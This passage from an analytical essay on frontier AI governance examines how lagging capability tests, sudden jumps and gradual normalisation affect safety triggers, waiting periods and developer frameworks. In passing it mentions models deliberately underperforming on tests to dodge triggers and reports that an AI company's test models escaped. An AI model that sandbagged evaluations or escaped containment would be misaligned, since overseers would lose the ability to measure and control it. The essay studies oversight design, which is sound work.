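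The cause matters because it affects whether the pace will change again. Progress could settle at the new rate if Anthropic adopted a better training method late, but it could keep accelerating if AI is doing more and more of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast, because they also depend on computing power for training and experiments. As easy discoveries run out, AI would have to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. She estimates that AI would now need to speed researchers up perhaps tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next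 year.

When AI progress speeds up, the gap between capabilities and tests grows even if no single model leaps ahead and the tests stay the same number of months behind. This differs from both a jump and a persistent lag as people usually imagine it. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year and the tests run four months late, so they are 5 points behind. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, they will soon be 9.5 points behind. Testers would have to cut the lag to about two months to return to the original gap.

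For the first four months after progress speeds up, the tests still show models from before the change, so the measured trend looks normal while the gap nearly doubles. If capabilities instead jump once by six months of normal progress, or 7.5 points, the gap grows more at first, but the extra gap closes after four months, when the tests catch up. Faster progress adds only 4.5 points to the gap, but the gap stays that much larger for as long as the faster pace continues. Added up over time, the extra gap from faster progress exceeds the extra gap from the jump after about nine months.

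## Policy triggers for a lag and for a jump

Developers can compensate for late tests by acting before the tests show danger. How early they must act depends on how late the tests are, how fast capabilities grow, how long safeguards take to build, and how large a jump they want to survive.

### How low to set the trigger

Suppose capability grows by *v* points a month and tests show its level *L* months late. When the tests show a level of *T*, the best model is already at *T* + *vL*. Safeguards take another *R* months, and by then the model is at *T* + *v*(*L* + *R*). If it also jumps by *J* points along the way, it reaches *T* + *v*(*L* + *R*) + *J*. The safeguards are in time only if that figure is no higher than the danger threshold, *y*\*. The highest trigger that works is therefore

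*T* = *y*\* − *v*(*L* + *R*) − *J*.

Take a danger threshold of 20, a lag of three months and a response time of four.

| Pace of progress | Trigger with no jump | Trigger with a jump of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| **1 point a month** | 13 | 6 |
| **2 points a month** | 6 | −1 |

If the scale starts at 0, a trigger of −1 means the developer should have acted before there was anything to measure. Doubling the pace lowers the trigger by as much as the jump does, because capabilities grow twice as much while the developer waits for the tests and safeguards.

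Allowing for a lag costs much less than allowing for a jump. If no jump comes, a trigger of 13 has the safeguards ready just as the model reaches 20, so none of the buffer is wasted. A trigger of 6 has them ready when the model is at 13, so the developer pays for seven months of safeguards that it does not yet need. Suppose each of those months costs 1 unit and the chance of a jump is 10%. The larger buffer is then worth having only if it would prevent more than 70 units of harm if a jump came, or more than 700 units if the chance is 1%.

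An unknown lag is as hard to plan for as a jump. If the developer assumes a lag of three months but it is nine, the trigger of 13 goes off when the model is at 22, and the safeguards arrive when it is at 26. To be safe with any lag from one to nine months, the developer would need a trigger of 7. If the lag turned out to be one month, the safeguards would then be ready eight months early. No buffer is large enough for a crossing that tests never detect, a possibility that Bova and colleagues include in their detection model.

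A developer can compensate for a steady, known lag with a modest buffer, but a large jump or an unknown lag may need one too wide for anyone to accept.

The response time is also uncertain. Anthropic published its plans for "ASL-3" safeguards, stricter protections against misuse and theft, in October 2024 and put them into effect in May 2025. Those seven months are a poor guide to how long an emergency response would take, because Anthropic was not responding to a warning and some of the measures were already in place. But if time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would roughly quadruple in seven months.

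### Buffers in the developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that effective compute could grow sixfold before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that no current technique could do so with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that reasoning would not hold if capabilities jumped.

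The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 has no such number. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the formula by setting "alert thresholds" that are meant to be triggered before a model can reach a critical capability level between two rounds of tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements made after testing.

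Neither text specifies the size of the margin, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has allowed for a lag of one month or six, or for any jump at all.

Even a well-placed score trigger depends on how accurately the scores reflect capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can mark the latest point at which someone must act, since the results are only a lower bound on capability. On that view, a developer that waits for the trigger has no room for delay, which may be one reason policies also rely on other kinds of trigger.

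| Trigger | Under a persistent lag | Under a jump | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test score with a buffer** | Works if the developer knows the lag | Works only if the buffer is wider than the jump | Safeguards come before anyone needs them |
| **Retesting at fixed intervals** | Limits the lag but does not remove it | Can leave a jump unnoticed until the next round | Rushed tests, or long gaps between them |
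| **Rate of progress** | Stays silent while the pace is steady | Goes off after the jump, if at all | Disputes about the cause |
| **Training compute** | Gives notice before training, however late the tests are | Catches jumps from bigger training runs but misses those from better methods | Burdens on large models that are harmless |
| **Safeguards unless tests rule out danger** | Works if testers admit how far behind they may be | Works if the safeguards already exist | More false alarms as tests saturate |
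| **Waiting period between models** | Lets the tests catch up if the wait is longer than the lag | Holds back the whole jump until the wait ends | Delays safe models as well |

### Testing by the calendar

When developers test only periodically, the latest result may be out of date by the usual lag plus a full testing interval. In the example, testing every three months lowers the trigger from 13 to 10, and testing every six months lowers it to 7.

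Anthropic made this trade in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, partly to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. By the formula, that was worth doing only if the better tests shortened the lag by about three months. They might have, given how much GPT-4 Turbo's results on memory flaws improved with better elicitation.

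Testing on a fixed schedule suits a steady lag better than a jump, since a new model can arrive the day after a round of tests. Anthropic's current policy therefore combines a schedule with triggers. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In between, it must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

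The comparison is with models that Anthropic has already analysed, so small improvements that escape analysis can add up and set off the trigger, as small deviations do on a CUSUM chart. But the policy doesn't define "significantly", and the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its decision.

### Triggers on the pace of progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling refers to progress itself, not to researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, double the rate means 81-fold growth.

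A threshold like this does not help with a steady lag, because a constant pace never triggers it. Developers can use it to tell when their other triggers are out of date. Suppose the tests in the earlier example show 10 when the pace doubles from 1 point a month to 2. The best model is actually at 13 and will reach 20 in three and a half months, but the safeguards take four, so the developer is already slightly late. If the developer ignores the change of pace and waits for the tests to show 13, the model will be at 27 before the safeguards are ready.

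A jump in capabilities can fail to meet the threshold's condition about causes. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold because it did not attribute the model's gains to AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The policy also did not require the company to restrict the model's release. The current policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. A jump in what criminals could do with a model's hacking skills would not by itself cross any of them, so the public had to rely on the company's discretion.

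The words "or expects" became important in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus to say that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

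The formula implies that a company should act on expected progress. Confirming an observed doubling takes several models, as the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump showed, and by then the buffer may be gone. But outsiders can't check an expectation. In this case, METR's estimate of nearly doubled progress, published the same month, gave some independent support. Next time there may be none, and a company that prefers not to meet a threshold could forecast slower progress.

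Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, an outside reviewer must now examine any Risk Report on models this capable if the public version is heavily redacted. The reviewer gets the report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. The company also plans stronger security and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI will search for threats. It promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Review and better security may be the right response to a danger that is months away, but if the danger has already arrived, the reviewer's 30 days alone mean a month of exposure.

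### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Companies know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start training, so the trigger works even if every capability test is a year late. A model also can't avoid the trigger by deliberately underperforming on tests.

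A limit on training compute also gives warning of jumps that come from larger training runs. If Mythos Preview was much larger than earlier models, as its price suggests, such a limit would have flagged it before it existed. The limit would miss jumps that come from better algorithms or from improvements after training.

A fixed number also goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could reach it without setting off the trigger. Leading models have exceeded 10^25 for years, so exceeding it doesn't distinguish an extraordinary new model from an ordinary one. The EU uses the figure mainly to decide which developers have to assess their models. A rough figure may be good enough for that, though the assessment itself still depends on tests.

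### Safeguards unless danger is ruled out

Most triggers require safeguards when there is evidence of danger, but a stricter rule requires them unless the developer has evidence of safety. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly followed the stricter rule, letting the company keep its weaker safeguards only while a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was too close to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

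OpenAI's precautions with Astra in August 2026 followed the same logic. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for High capability, and during development too for Critical capability, so the company restricted internal work as well.

A rule like this automatically widens the buffer when tests get worse. Suppose the tests show a level of 10, but testers admit that the true level could be anywhere from 10 to 21. That range includes the danger threshold of 20, so the developer must add safeguards, even though its best estimate may be only 13. If better tests narrow the range to between 10 and 15, the developer can wait to add them. It doesn't need to know the exact lag, as long as it is honest about how large the lag might be.

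The rule can also work for a jump if the safeguards have already been built and every new model stays under them until tests clear it. Anthropic could act quickly in May 2025 because it had been preparing ASL-3 for months. If a model jumped past the next level as well, a precautionary rule would require protections that did not exist, and the only way to comply would be to stop using the model.

The obvious objection is false alarms, because a saturated test can't rule anything out and the safeguards then apply to every new model, dangerous or not. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with the research ability of Opus 4.6. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely only on increasingly subjective judgements. Writing a report is a small enough burden to accept even for models that turn out to be harmless,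 but withholding a release is not.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a deeper objection to rules under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or halt development. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. The decision would come down to unprincipled judgements made under great pressure to continue, and companies might carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval." This is a strong objection to relying on auditors' approval, but a weaker one to the precaution of May 2025, when the lack of a convincing case led to more protection.

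Westover also compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Under the formula, the driver would brake earlier to allow for this, but that works only if someone can reasonably estimate the stopping distance.

### Waiting periods between models

A waiting period can apply without a test to trigger it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US legislation that would include a waiting period before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors. He suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could make much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

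Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

A wait gives tests time to catch up only if it is at least as long as the lag. With the three-month lag in the example, a 90-day wait would be just long enough and a 60-day wait would not. Fourteen days would barely be enough for METR to complete one evaluation, which takes it at least one to two weeks, but is still much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic allowed for its first alignment review of Mythos Preview. The wait covers only research aimed at better capabilities, so staff could still use the model for other work. That use would leave the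 risk of theft and some risk of misbehaviour inside the company, but it would also help staff discover faults that tests had missed.

Waiting periods seem to do little to slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI takeoff to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

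| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 days** | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid much of the wait.

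Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. This assumes smooth progress. If each model is normally 2 points better than the last, researchers who have to wait use a model 2 points weaker than the new one. If the new model jumps a further 7 points, they are 9 points behind until the wait ends. A waiting period therefore holds back progress more when capabilities jump, unlike a score trigger with a fixed buffer, which holds it back less. But the wait ends on a set date, whether or not anyone understands the new model by then.

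Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. A delay that hardly affects capabilities can still be useful if the developer uses it to work on safeguards it would otherwise have finished late.

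Other proposals would slow the pace directly, without waiting for any sign of danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up." In the formula, halving the pace from 2 points a month to 1 raises the trigger from 6 back to 13, even if the tests don't improve. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

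elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waits, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a wait has more effect in the long run. Neither removes the danger of a jump, since a breakthrough can come from a small share of a very large amount of computing power.

A wait and a test-score trigger also both need enforcement. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a wait without audited reports of how companies use their computing power, because a company could run the forbidden work on machines that no one monitors. A test-score trigger has a similar problem, because a developer that hid a model to evade a wait could also hide it from testers.

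### Costs, and who gets to judge

Each of these triggers sometimes goes off when there is no danger, and the cost of a false alarm depends on the response it requires. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding safeguards. In the example, a score of 6 could require closer monitoring and a plan for the next level of security, while a score of 13 would start the expensive work. Planning ahead would shorten the response time, so the trigger for the expensive work could be set higher. A developer would then spend much less on protection against a jump that never comes, but would have less protection if one did.

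Withholding or delaying a model also hurts the people it would have helped. Amodei gives medical research as his main reason for working on AI. He regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the pace, but complains that no one knows what this means in practice. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version if its supporters don't work out the details.

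Others think the proposed delays are far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who should stop the car, not just slow down. Unlike Westover's driver, who can see the cliff but doesn't trust the brakes, Häggström's driver can't see the cliff. That leaves no danger threshold to measure a buffer from, so the formula can't be used to decide when to brake. This uncertainty seems smaller for hacking, where tests found Astra's ability before release, than for a model's hidden aims.

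The rules that work best when tests are weak also depend most on judgement. Almost anyone can check a count of training operations, but whoever decides whether a developer has ruled out danger, or whether a model is "significantly" more capable, has a great deal of power. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

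Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees, despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own. An agency with that power could favour one company by delaying its rivals, or come to depend on the companies for the expertise it needs to judge them.

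The institutions that would make these judgements do not fully exist either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI is detailed on how federal law would override state law, but much less so on how to measure capabilities, where to put the thresholds or who would assess the models. If lawmakers passed the detailed parts first, states could lose their own rules before there was a working trigger to replace them.

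## Whether gradual change weakens the response

A trigger doesn't protect anyone if the people in charge of it move it or ignore it. Those who fear a persistent lag often suspect that steady progress makes people do both. They compare people to the frog in the story, which jumps out of boiling water but sits still until it dies if the water is heated slowly.

### The frog

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz slowly heated frogs in water in 1869 while searching for the location of the soul. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to escape at 25°C. Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 reported that even intact frogs stayed. In one of Fratscher's experiments, the water went from 20°C to 38°C over 2 hours and 16 minutes, and the frog stopped breathing without leaving.

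Goltz raised the water temperature by about 3.8°C a minute, Heinzmann by a little under 0.2°C and Fratscher by about 0.13°C. In 1888 William Sedgwick concluded that these different heating rates explained the disagreement, and that a frog would not react if the heating was gradual enough.

Modern biologists reject the story. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo warmed 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container, at rates from 0.17°C to 0.87°C a minute. All 15 climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and the speed of heating made no difference. The slowest rate was about the same as Heinzmann's and slightly faster than Fratscher's, so slow heating alone probably doesn't explain Heinzmann's result. The team also tested 15 severely dehydrated frogs, and eight stayed in the container and died. The story is also wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, since it dies at once.

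The story is therefore false of healthy frogs, but people could still behave as it describes.

### What people stop remarking on

The best measurement of this effect comes from a study of tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. They used each county's previous 15 years of temperatures to estimate how past weather affected which temperatures people remarked on.

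People tweeted more about cold weather when it was unusually cold for the place and season. But once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer tweeted more about it. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, though that estimate is less precise.

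Moore and colleagues also checked whether people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted to them. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years.

A moving baseline can hide a large change. If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with five years before, every year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 40 years and 2°C of warming. In simulations of this century with high emissions, Moore and colleagues found that an average of 26% of years would seem cooler than normal. Similarly, if AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, anyone who compares the best model with the best one a year earlier will find a tenfold increase every year, and may conclude that nothing has changed. They would notice if the pace picked up, because the yearly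 increase would grow.

This finding applies more to the public than to evaluators. A written danger threshold, like the 1981 to 1990 average, stays fixed even as people get used to strong models. The public has no such fixed point, and legislators tend to act when the public is paying attention. Even for the public, the evidence is indirect. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show that people's views on climate change were affected.

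The study is also only partly about gradual change. People became less surprised by large departures from normal temperatures, 3°C in the main example, when these recurred year after year. They might get used to a series of jumps in AI capabilities in much the same way.

### Frozen or not frozen

The way gradual change is presented affects how seriously people take it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs to show equally strong trends.

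People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. That is a moderate difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. With data from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether graphs of the data showed a sudden shift. None of them did, but 73% of people who saw lake data thought so, as did 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact higher.

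A frontier safety framework turns a smooth rise in capabilities into a yes or a no, much as the lake freezing or not does for temperature. "Astra has reached Critical" may therefore get a stronger reaction than another point on a rising line. This is a reason to have written thresholds, separate from any use they have in measurement, but it holds only while tests can give a clear answer. They can't for a model in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity."

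In the same experiment, more than half of those who looked at a smoothly changing temperature record saw a break that wasn't there, so people who think they have seen AI jump may be mistaken too. However, the experiments measured ratings given shortly after looking at a graph, and someone who rates a danger at 7.5 may do no more about it than someone who rates it at 6.6.

### Experts can get used to things too

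Evaluators may also overlook gradual change, even though measurement is their job. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that his own profession did. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he wrote, takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures losses from there. The next generation starts from the smaller stocks, so nobody registers the whole decline. He called this the "shifting baseline syndrome". His essay was a page long and relied on anecdotes, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is.

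In AI, a generation of staff may last only a few years. An evaluator who started in 2023 began with GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, while one who started in 2026 began with models that could work for many hours. Pauly's remedy was to use old records. AI companies have many, but they can't retest models they have retired.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 account of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes a situation closer to that of AI developers. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that a ring had eroded. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint would still seal, and accepted the risk. When later flights caused worse damage, they analysed and accepted that too.

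When a ring eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, managers described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all. *Challenger* launched on January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, despite warnings from the booster contractor's engineers the evening before. A joint failed and all seven people on board died.

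Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules, using a formal risk review to approve one small departure after another.

NASA drifted despite having plenty of written criteria, which counts against the idea that such criteria protect experts from drift. A developer could drift in the same way by finding a reason to accept each model that comes a little closer to the threshold than the last.

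The comparison has limits. Vaughan studied *Challenger* because it ended in disaster, but organisations also accept many deviations that turn out to be harmless. An agency that tolerated no unexpected wear would never have flown. NASA's engineers were judging damage they had not planned for, whereas an AI developer can set its threshold before any model gets near it. That is an advantage, provided the developer doesn't move the threshold later.

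### What developers have changed

Developers have in fact revised their frameworks often. These are some of the main changes at three companies:

| Company and date | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Tests at least every six months instead of every three | Looser | Less rushed testing |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Persuasion is no longer one of the tracked dangers | Looser | Other company policies deal with it |
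| **OpenAI, April 2025** | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser | The rival's release would already have changed the risk |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Left for the next level of security |
| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | A new threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Models might greatly change people's beliefs in high-stakes settings |
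| **Anthropic, 2026** | Delay under certain conditions replaces the commitment to pause | Looser | If one company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead |
| **Anthropic, 2026** | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | Outsiders can examine the company's reasoning |

Most of these changes loosened something, but that alone doesn't show drift. If a threshold were a company's best guess at where danger begins, new evidence should raise it about as often as it lowers it. But companies wrote their first frameworks with little evidence and some deliberate caution, so companies that learned honestly from new evidence would relax their rules more often than they tightened them.

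The timing of a revision and the reasons for it are more informative. A justified revision rests on something the company has learned about the danger or about its tests, and would make sense even if no model were near the threshold. Anthropic's longer testing interval roughly meets that standard. It looks worse in light of *Challenger*, because the company had just missed the old deadline by three days, and changing a rule after breaking it is how deviance becomes normal. Still, better elicitation is a benefit, and the company disclosed the missed deadline.

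The change to ASL-3 security is harder to defend. It took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level of protection. The company may have been right that defences against sophisticated insiders belong at a higher level. But it decided this just before it had to comply, when a company's judgement is least reliable.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is harder to judge. By then, its models had reached Medium for persuasion, one level below the score that would have blocked release under the 2023 rules. Five months after the decision, Google DeepMind added a threshold for much the same danger. It is debatable whether persuasion can be measured well enough to set a threshold, but companies were clearly not all getting used to the danger at the same rate.

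The biggest change, the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause, doesn't fit well with the story of the frog that fails to notice the water heating. Anthropic said it saw the danger growing and explained that it did not want to stop while its rivals continued. It was responding to competition, and its explanation doesn't imply that the danger is smaller than it once thought. A jump in capabilities might not have changed the decision, since a company under the same pressure could give the same reason.

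Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. The old threshold was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The current one requires either models that could replace the whole research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress. Replacing the whole staff is a much higher bar, so Anthropic appears to have raised the threshold as models approached it. But it was not simply moving the threshold out of reach, because it declared the new one met in November 2026, within months of adopting it. The change in consequences is more worrying, because crossing the threshold now leads mainly to review and stronger security.

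Small revisions can also add up without anyone objecting to any one of them. Anthropic lists three versions of its policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy of each, which suggests it isn't trying to hide the changes. But readers who compare each version only with the last can miss the cumulative change, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did. To see it, they would also need to compare each version with the one from September 2023.

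Anthropic does something like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic completed it in October, almost three months early. Anyone can check the result against the original wording, which makes it harder for the goals to shift unnoticed.

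### Waiting for a fire alarm

People can notice a danger and still do nothing because nobody else is doing anything. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

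Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to look calm while checking how others are reacting, and the others look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He argues that AI will never give people such an alarm. An impressive feat by a machine may only show that the task was easier than people thought, as he believes was mostly true when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Experts can always dispute what the latest advance means, so anyone who waits for an indisputable sign will wait until it is too late.

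If Yudkowsky is right, a jump has less advantage over gradual progress than it seems to. A large jump would be a clearer sign of danger, but people could still argue about it, as they did about Claude Mythos Preview.

Grace (2021), who founded AI Impacts, replies in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't work like this even for fires. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing. The person alone got up to investigate, while the people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were. Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people slower to act, but thinks accumulating evidence, discussion, and a few individuals willing to look silly first usually lead them to act.

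A summary of *Beyond fire alarms* on the forum LessWrong lists dangers that people took seriously without any single alarm, including the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, nuclear weapons and climate change. These examples show that people can respond to gradual evidence, but not that they respond in time, and climate change is a poor example of a timely response.

Grace also suggests that an alarm can help cautious people by giving them something objective to point to, so they don't have to justify their own fear. Capability thresholds can do this for evaluators. "The model passed the Critical threshold" is easier to say in a meeting than "I'm frightened of this model." When the tests are saturated, evaluators have only ambiguous evidence to point to again.

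### One jump and one letter

The response to Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that a jump provokes action. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected banks and other institutions access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. Steady progress had not led to a meeting like the one that same month, when the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the chief executives of the country's top banks to warn them, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

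By comparison, one response to accumulating evidence was an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It argues that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that the letter does not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

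Some of the people who signed measure capabilities professionally, and they do not sound complacent about gradual change. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that after three years of working on capability evaluations, the recent pace "has been a shock". Dawn Song of Meta cited two hacking benchmarks as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws. These people were alarmed enough to sign and comment, so their views are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues had stopped worrying.

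The letter also supports Grace's side. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm serves to establish common knowledge, and here a thousand people did that by signing the letter. He could fairly reply that they signed late and asked for very little.

Mythos Preview had a much faster effect than the letter. It changed who could use a model from the day Anthropic announced it, while the letter asked for tools that don't exist yet. But the letter may owe as much to sudden events as to gradual ones. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped. Sam Altman connected that incident with the possible need to slow down.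 Mythos Preview had appeared less than four months earlier.

The restricted release also had gradual causes. Anthropic had spent years writing policies about dangerous models, and it chose to present this one as dangerous. A less worried company might have released the same model and promoted it as a productivity tool. There is only one case on each side, and the causes overlap so much that nobody can say whether jumps generally get a better response.

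### Alarms that fade or misfire

The response to Mythos Preview was less impressive in the months after the initial alarm. After warning the banks, the Federal Reserve went at least three months without access to the model.

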